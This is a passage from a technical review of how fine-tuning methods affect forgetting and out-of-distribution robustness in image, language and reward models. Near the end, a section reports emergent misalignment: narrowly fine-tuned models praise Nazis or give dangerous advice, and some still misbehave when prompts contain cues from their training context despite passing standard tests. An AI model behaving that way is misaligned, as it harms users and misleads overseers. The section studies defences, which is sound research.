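Rescaling the two-layer network this way before fine-tuning changes what L2-SP does. To make the same change in the network's function, the first layer now has to move ten times as far and the second a tenth as far. The L2-SP penalty becomes 100 times larger for the first layer and 100 times smaller for the second, so the same λ favours a different solution. EWC's penalty stays the same, because the importance of each first-layer weight falls by a factor of 100 and that of each second-layer weight rises by the same factor. Interpolation is also unaffected,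 since mixing two models rescaled in the same way gives the same result as rescaling their mixture. This may partly explain why interpolation did better than L2-SP on CLIP.

In practice, the problem is less severe than in the example, because the loss is constant along a rescaling. Its gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and small gradient steps hardly move the weights that way. Distance can still be a useful guide to robustness when all the models start from the same copy of θ0, but it cannot be the underlying cause, because two networks with identical predictions can be at very different distances from θ0. The choice of copy also affects training. According to *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), two rescaled copies can compute very different functions after one step of gradient descent.

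### Change in the model's outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from its original ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y)·ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

averaged over inputs from the new task. π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the pretrained and fine-tuned models give to answer y, and the sum runs over all answers.

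Two equally accurate models can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose the task is to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and the pretrained model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. A fine-tuned model that keeps these probabilities has a divergence of 0. A fine-tuned model that gives "0" a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each is also always right, but its divergence is about 2.08.

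Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can, running each method with many settings. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially. Reinforcement learning was not explicitly penalized for diverging from the starting model, but it tends to find a solution close to that model because it reweights answers the model already gives.

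To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers pretrained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Using about 500 runs per method, they fitted a curve relating forgetting to each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

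| Change between the pretrained and fine-tuned models | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Euclidean change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
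| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Divergence predicts forgetting far better than any of the weight measures listed, although these don't include the plain Euclidean distance that L2-SP penalises. In the language models, the R² for divergence was lower, at 0.71.

To test whether divergence causes forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training answers. For each digit, they calculated which distribution over correct answers was closest to the pretrained model's own distribution, and drew labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods therefore comes from the choice of training answers, at least in this small network.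 However, answers closer to the model's own probably also require smaller changes to its features, so the experiment does not separate the effect of changing outputs from the effect of changing features.

Divergence on the new task is a limited explanation of OOD loss because it depends only on what the model does with new-task inputs. In the linear example from Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning and LP-FT end with identical outputs on all the training inputs, but only LP-FT is correct on other inputs. No measure based on the training outputs could tell the two models apart. Shenfeld and colleagues tested forgetting, not OOD accuracy, and say they cannot explain why a larger divergence on one task should damage others.

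### Change in the model's features

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, constrain features instead of weights. Their method, LDIFS, trains with the loss

L_task + λ·(1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ0(xᵢ)‖²,

where Φ(xᵢ) joins the features of image xᵢ from several layers of the network and N is the number of images. Every image comes from the fine-tuning set, so the method needs no pretraining data. Penalising only the last layer's features did not work well.

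They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of ten tasks, including satellite images, traffic signs and ImageNet. To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned image encoder, trained a new output layer on each of the other tasks, and compared its accuracy with that of an output layer trained on the original encoder. The table averages the results over the ten fine-tuning tasks. In all three rows, fine-tuning started with an output layer already fitted to the task.

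| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task (%) | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| L2-SP | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

Models trained with LDIFS forgot less on average than those trained with L2-SP and learned the new task slightly better, although their weights ended further from θ0. This is the most direct evidence that preserving features matters more than keeping the weights close. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers caused the largest losses, which were 8.7 points with full fine-tuning, 2.1 with L2-SP and 0.3 with LDIFS. But models trained on cars and on CIFAR-100 forgot less with L2-SP than with LDIFS, and L2-SP by itself removed most of the average loss. Distance is therefore a fairly good proxy for feature change in this experiment.

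The penalty also affected features of images it did not use. After fine-tuning on satellite images, the features of traffic signs and everyday objects stayed closer to their pretrained values than with any other method tested. This makes it plausible that LDIFS would help on unfamiliar styles of the same classes, but Mukhoti and colleagues did not measure OOD accuracy.

Their results seem to conflict with the table from Shenfeld and colleagues, in which changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly. The choice of measure may explain some of the conflict. When Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether their language models still placed the same Wikipedia paragraphs near each other, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The arrangement of features may matter more than how far each activation moves. A penalty on activations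 can also reduce forgetting even if the distance they move is a poor way to compare training methods.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the features of fine-tuned CLIP models with the pretrained model's on ImageNet-A, an OOD dataset, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the images identically. In the deepest layer, the model with the best OOD accuracy scored 0.92 and the one with the worst scored 0.67. This fits the feature explanation, but it compares only two models.

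### Low-rank and sparse updates

If learning a new task requires changing the weights in only a few directions, the rest of the update might be noise that damages older skills. Removing the weakest directions should then protect those skills with little loss on the new task. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this by taking the singular value decomposition of each layer's update and discarding the directions with the smallest singular values.

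On 20 smaller image tasks, CLIP kept almost all its accuracy with only 5% of the directions. On ImageNet, removing the weak directions lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's energy (its squared length). The appendix describes this setting as 95% of the singular values, which would be a different cutoff, but reports the same outcome.

The ImageNet result counts against low rank as a general explanation. It also fits poorly with distance as an explanation, because truncation brings the model slightly closer to θ0. With 95% of the energy left, the update is about 97% (√0.95) of its original length. The 20-task result is weaker evidence than it looks, since it covers accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks and not on shifted data.

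However, the truncation test does not rule out a benefit from low rank during training. LoRA can adjust its few directions to make up for the missing ones, whereas truncation after training removes parts of a solution that the network learned as a whole. But LoRA can also create new dominant directions that cause forgetting, so low rank does not guarantee safety.

Sparsity has similar problems as an explanation. A sparse update can move the weights further from θ0 than a dense one, so the sparsity and distance explanations can lead to opposite predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether sparse updates explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. In their runs, the sparsity came from bfloat16 rounding. It disappeared with a more precise format, but performance stayed the same. All their training methods produced full-rank updates.

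### Averaging solutions that rely on different features

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the benefit of interpolation to a mixture of spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the paper's example, the training data show camels with brown fur on sand, cows with dotted fur on grass, and black dogs on floors. One model relies on shape and background, and another on shape and fur. Both then receive an image of a brown dog on grass.

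| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree on the evidence from shape and their mistakes point to different animals.

Their theory extends this to many features. Suppose each of two models uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap, and each spurious feature has a 90% chance of being redrawn at random from the three classes. If ties split evenly, one model is wrong 13.5% of the time and the average of the two 2.7%. (The formula that Lin and colleagues print for one model gives 8.1%, apparently because it undercounts ties.)

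Real models show the same pattern. When Lin and colleagues interpolated CLIP with its fine-tuned version, the interpolated model was correct on a substantial share of OOD images that both original models got wrong, so interpolation must do more than choose the better of two answers for each image. Averaging the scores of any two models with different errors can have the same effect, so this result does not prove that spurious features are responsible.

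A controlled experiment gives better support. Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. Each patch predicted the digit in training but was unreliable in testing. At the mildest shift, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. With only one coloured patch, both networks learned the same cue and averaging helped little.

The theory also predicts that averaging works less well when one model is much more confident than the other. Fine-tuned CLIP had an average confidence above 70% on ImageNet-A but an accuracy of only 37%. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it with label smoothing and blended pairs of images, which both reduce overconfidence, and then interpolated. The OOD average rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change in ID accuracy. Part of this gain could come from a better fine-tuned model, but dividing the ordinary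 fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before interpolation improved the average nearly as much.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that diversity alone is not enough, because methods that train models to rely on different features cannot generalise efficiently without further assumptions that favour the right features. CLIP's pretraining may supply such assumptions. GMixout's results also suggest that averaging accounts for only part of its benefit, since its moving anchor without masks gave about half of the full method's gain on sketches.

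### Which results fit, and how to separate the explanations

The four explanations overlap, and more than one could be true. The table sets each against results from this section and earlier ones.

| Explanation | A result it accounts for | A result it does not account for |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance | L2-SP reduces forgetting in CLIP | LDIFS travels further than L2-SP and forgets less |
| Small change in outputs or features | Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy | Soups improve OOD results on iWildCam, where the pretrained model has little skill to preserve |
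| Low rank or sparsity | LoRA forgets less than Mixout after training on ImageNet | Removing weak directions from an ImageNet update lowers OOD accuracy |
| Averaging different solutions | Interpolation corrects images that both models get wrong | A single LoRA run keeps much of CLIP's OOD accuracy on DomainNet |

A first test could use the 70 public CLIP models from the original soup experiment, which would require no training. For each model, a researcher could measure the distance from θ0, the rank of the update, and the change in outputs and features on both photographs and sketches. Comparing models with similar ID accuracy would show which measure best predicts OOD accuracy. However, the measures probably rise and fall together, so the test might not identify a cause.

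A stronger test would hold distance fixed while features vary. A researcher could fine-tune several models to the same distance from θ0, each with a different strength of feature penalty, and compare those with equal ID accuracy. If distance alone protects a model, the penalty should not affect OOD accuracy. The equivalent test for rank would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal accuracy and equal divergence from the pretrained model's outputs. Any remaining advantage for LoRA would have to come from something else, such as the rank itself.

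Averaging needs a different control, because a soup is usually closer to θ0 than its ingredients are. If two updates have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, their average is √((1 + 0.2)/2), or about 77%, of that length. A wider angle shortens it further, so the larger gains from more diverse models could be partly due to the shorter distance. To check, a researcher could scale the averaged update up to its ingredients' length and test the model again. If the OOD gain remained, the shorter distance could not be its cause.

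## Do the findings hold for language models and reward models?

Language models rarely have an exact counterpart to ImageNet's sketches, so researchers measure robustness in other ways. Some fine-tune a model on one subject and then test general abilities such as trivia or following instructions. A fall in these scores is forgetting, though some papers call it a loss of OOD accuracy. A reward model is trained to score answers as people would, and its closest equivalent to an OOD test is a set of preferences from a different source. Fine-tuning can also damage safe behaviour a model learned earlier.

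Some findings from image models carry over better than others. Interpolation, the remedy that needs the least compute for CLIP, fails in many of these tests. Limiting changes to the model's outputs and taking smaller training steps each reduce the damage considerably.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used written solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when they were correct. The table gives average accuracy for four of the models on five mathematics tests and on seven tests of general ability.

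| Model | Mathematics: before | Supervised | Reinforcement | General ability: before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.9 | 11.5 | 19.1 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 35.9 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning left general ability intact, as it did in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. The three larger models learned more mathematics from supervised fine-tuning but lost about 3 to 4.5 points of general ability.

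Xu and colleagues then multiplied each update by factors from 0 to 2. Factors below 1 interpolate between the original and trained models, while factors above 1 extend the update past the trained model. They looked for factors at which the rescaled model beat the trained model on both mathematics and general ability. For supervised fine-tuning, all such factors were below 1, so the best models came from undoing part of the update. For reinforcement learning, they were above 1, and general ability stayed near its original level even with the extended update.

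Supervised fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning, 0.00001 against 0.000001. The supervised runs may have gone too far and the reinforcement learning runs stopped too early, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that learning rates and training length can shift the best factor. If the reinforcement learning updates were much shorter, doubling them could still leave a model nearer θ0 than supervised fine-tuning does. The result is a good reason to try factors above 1 after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish a general difference between the two methods.

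The same experiments show that models can behave very similarly without being close in weight space. Xu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to match the predictions of the version trained by reinforcement learning. The copy reached almost the same scores, and the gap between the two models' predictions shrank by 92% on mathematics and 83% on the general tests. Yet its weights ended as far from the other model's weights as θ0 had been.

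Supervised fine-tuning changed Qwen3-8B's predictions twice as much as reinforcement learning did on mathematics, and 13 times as much on the general tests. Across methods, forgetting followed the change on the general tests more consistently than the change on mathematics. This is partly expected, because forgetting and the first of these changes were both measured on the general tests. It also fits the earlier objection that a model's outputs on the new task can't fully determine what happens elsewhere.

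### Interpolation and LoRA in larger language models

Early evidence favoured weight averaging. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The model loses some of its other abilities as a result, which is known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many remedies, including penalties and LoRA, and found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF was particularly effective. It then proposed using different averaging ratios for different layers, chosen to maximise reward at a given alignment tax. This improved the trade-off between reward and alignment tax on models including OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B.

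Later tests that used supervised fine-tuning were less favourable. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on separate tasks and measured general ability as the average score on four tests: world knowledge, knowledge in Chinese, mathematics and programming. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.0%. Each cell gives the score on the fine-tuning task, followed by general ability.

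| Fine-tuning task | Full fine-tuning | Interpolation | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 89.0 / 14.0 | 88.9 / 43.3 | 86.6 / 62.0 |
| WikiQA (general questions) | 96.6 / 12.4 | 95.8 / 12.6 | 95.5 / 62.0 |
| Winogrande (filling in a missing word) | 82.0 / 17.1 | 83.0 / 50.5 | 81.0 / 61.4 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 64.6 / 15.6 | 63.9 / 47.3 | 64.8 / 59.5 |
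| MedQA (medical questions) | 63.6 / 45.0 | 64.7 / 53.8 | 64.0 / 56.5 |

LoRA preserved most of the model's general ability and lost at most 2.4 points on the new task. Interpolation recovered much of the loss on some tasks and almost none on WikiQA. A penalty on the absolute size of the update kept general ability between 54% and 59% but lowered the score on the new task by up to eight points.

Full fine-tuning did unusually severe damage here. After four of the five tasks, the model could no longer solve any of the programming problems. This suggests the training was harsher than necessary. Liu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate narrowed LoRA's lead on smaller models, and it might have done the same here.

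The method that Huang and colleagues propose deletes part of the update after training. It ranks each entry by

|Δᵢ|·(1 − m/|θ0,ᵢ|),

where m is the average size of the pretrained weights in the same matrix. It therefore tends to keep large changes to weights that were already large. On RTE, the pruned model scored 89.7% and kept all its general ability (62.4%). So a full update can contain what the task needs along with a great deal that only does harm, even when interpolation fails to separate the two.

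### Smaller and adaptive learning rates

A lower learning rate can have much of the same effect as constraining the weights. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FINCH, a method that adjusts the rate throughout training, taking smaller steps when the training loss is high.

The argument starts from plain gradient descent. Under mild assumptions, the length of the gradient is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss on the current batch. A step with learning rate η therefore raises the loss on older tasks by at most roughly Cη√L, for some constant C. To keep this bound the same at every step, FINCH sets

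η = κ/√L,

where κ is a constant to tune. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate at 0.00005.

Prashant and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B on facts about invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following. The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of model and task.

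| Method | Target-task score relative to full fine-tuning (points) | Change in older abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | −10.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | −9.3 | −0.8 |
| Distance penalty | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | −2.3 | −12.6 |
| LoRA | −2.4 | −6.1 |
| FINCH | +1.1 | −0.7 |

FINCH cut forgetting by 93%, and a small constant learning rate cut it by 92%. However, the model still learned the new task with FINCH's adaptive rate, while the small constant rate lowered the target score by 3 to 18 points. The largest losses came on the invented authors, where the model had to learn facts it could not have already known.

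Interpolation reduced forgetting in only one of the six settings. This may be because Prashant and colleagues searched over learning rates for each method and kept the checkpoint that did best on the target task. For interpolation at α = 0.5, that rule can favour a run that moves the weights twice as far as ordinary fine-tuning would, so halving the update only brings the model back to where ordinary fine-tuning would have stopped. They also tried only one α and one penalty strength (0.001), so the table is a weak test of how well either method can limit forgetting when tuned to do so.

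The theory doesn't fully explain FINCH's success either. The factor √L comes from the length of the gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels that length when it sets the step size. The benefit may come from taking small steps early, when the model fits the new data worst. AdamW may also be why limiting the gradient's length helped so little. Cutting the limit from 1 to 0.01 on Qwen3-4B reduced the loss of older abilities only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

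Some of the measured forgetting is a change in style. After full fine-tuning on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's answers on the instruction-following test shrank from about 1,720 characters to 570, which makes it harder to satisfy requests about length or format. But the model also became less truthful. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 2.6 with FINCH.

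### Reward models and unfamiliar preferences

Reward models allow a strict test of OOD accuracy, because the task stays the same while the source of the preferences changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. They trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on one half of a preference dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on those labels. This imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

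The ANCHOR method penalizes the squared distance between the model's last-layer features and those of a frozen pretrained copy, measured on the words of each answer. It resembles LDIFS, the feature penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues used on CLIP, except that LDIFS covers several layers. All the reward models used LoRA, at rank 16 unless noted.

The table shows how often each model preferred the better of two answers after training on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Guessing would give 50%.

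| Model or method | HelpSteer3, ID (%) | Anthropic Helpful, OOD (%) | UltraFeedback, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker model that supplied the labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.75 | 75.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Early stopping | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| LoRA at rank 8 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
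| Distance penalty (L2-SP) | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

On out-of-distribution data, every method except interpolation at α = 0.5 did better than ordinary training. L2-SP did best on UltraFeedback, and ANCHOR did best on the other two datasets. Interpolation helped a little at α = 0.75 but ruined the model at 0.5. A likely reason for this failure is that the output layer, which turns features into a score, has no pretrained counterpart, as with the object detectors that Bui and colleagues tested.

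In two other settings, interpolation at α = 0.75 lowered all three scores. With a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, ID accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.5% and accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59.4% to 55.4%. With Llama trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, the scores fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Early stopping and a lower rank also lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on every dataset. ANCHOR raised its accuracy on two datasets but lowered it by 2.6 points on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues report L2-SP results only for the Llama setting shown in the table, so its good result there needs replication.

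A penalty 100 times stronger than the one in the table kept the Llama model's features closer to the pretrained ones, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful dropped from 61.2% to 58.2%.

ANCHOR also closes only a small part of the OOD gap. Across all the datasets and both model families, ordinary training scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's true labels, and ANCHOR scored 5.5 points below. Even a model trained on the original dataset's true labels was 5.2 points behind. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the datasets, such as answer length and judging rules, which a pull towards θ0 cannot remove.

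Ramé and other researchers at Google DeepMind introduced an earlier method, WARM, in 2024. It averages the weights of several reward models to make the reward harder to exploit when a language model trains against it. On summarisation, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Le and colleagues did not test an averaged reward model, so it is unclear how one would compare with ANCHOR or L2-SP on unfamiliar preferences.

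### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. If this happens because the model forgets its safety training, methods that keep its weights close to their values before fine-tuning should help.

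Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defences on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. One penalises the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the training data, and another is LDIFS. A third mixes 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the original model does. The table shows the share of the 7-billion-weight model's answers to general questions that were misaligned, with each figure from one run.

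| Harmful training data | No defence (%) | KL penalty (%) | Feature penalty, LDIFS (%) | Selected harmless examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the broad misbehaviour, while LDIFS removed almost none. One might have expected the reverse, because LDIFS protected other skills well in the CLIP experiments. The LDIFS penalty may have been too weak, since models trained with it learned the narrow harmful behaviour about as fully as undefended models, although Kaczér and colleagues did try several strengths.

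The KL penalty made learning harder. It cut misaligned answers within the training subject by 31% to 62%, which means the model learned less from its training data. In a harmless test, the model had to simplify expressions in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. It scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the KL penalty. On more realistic tasks, the penalty did little or no harm. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, rose from 41.6% to 44.6%, and accuracy on school mathematics after reinforcement learning fell from 90.7% to 87.7%. The selected harmless examples caused no such losses, so changing the data worked better overall than keeping the model near its starting point.

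Low-rank updates did not prevent emergent misalignment. All the supervised runs used LoRA at rank 32, and Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work that produced it with rank 1 in only a few layers.

A distance penalty might even make broad misalignment more likely. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and others' finding that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned on only one subject. Suppose a broadly misaligned solution lies at distance 1 from θ0, a narrowly misaligned one lies at distance 1.5, and both fit the training data equally well. L2-SP with λ = 0.1 then adds 0.05 to the loss of the broad solution and 0.11 to that of the narrow one, so training would tend towards the broad one. Kaczér and colleagues did not test a penalty on the weights, so this is a conjecture.

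The low rates in the table may also overstate how safe the defended models are. The main test uses eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, models can pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original training context. Soligo and others also report that even a little further training without the KL penalty brings back the broad misbehaviour.

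### Methods without a good test on large models

Mixout has the least evidence, because its text experiments and GMixout's all used BERT models. Random masking has worked on a model with 13 billion weights, but the experiments that measured forgetting used models with at most 3 billion weights.

The results for soups, including WARM, don't show how well averaging weights preserves a large language model's other abilities, and the detailed evidence for Model Stock and MonoSoup comes from CLIP.

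Researchers have tested interpolation, LoRA and distance penalties more, but mostly on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems. Several of these comparisons also tested each method at only one strength or chose its settings by target-task accuracy alone. Of the defences against emergent misalignment, the KL penalty has been tested at 32 billion weights, but only in combination with LoRA.
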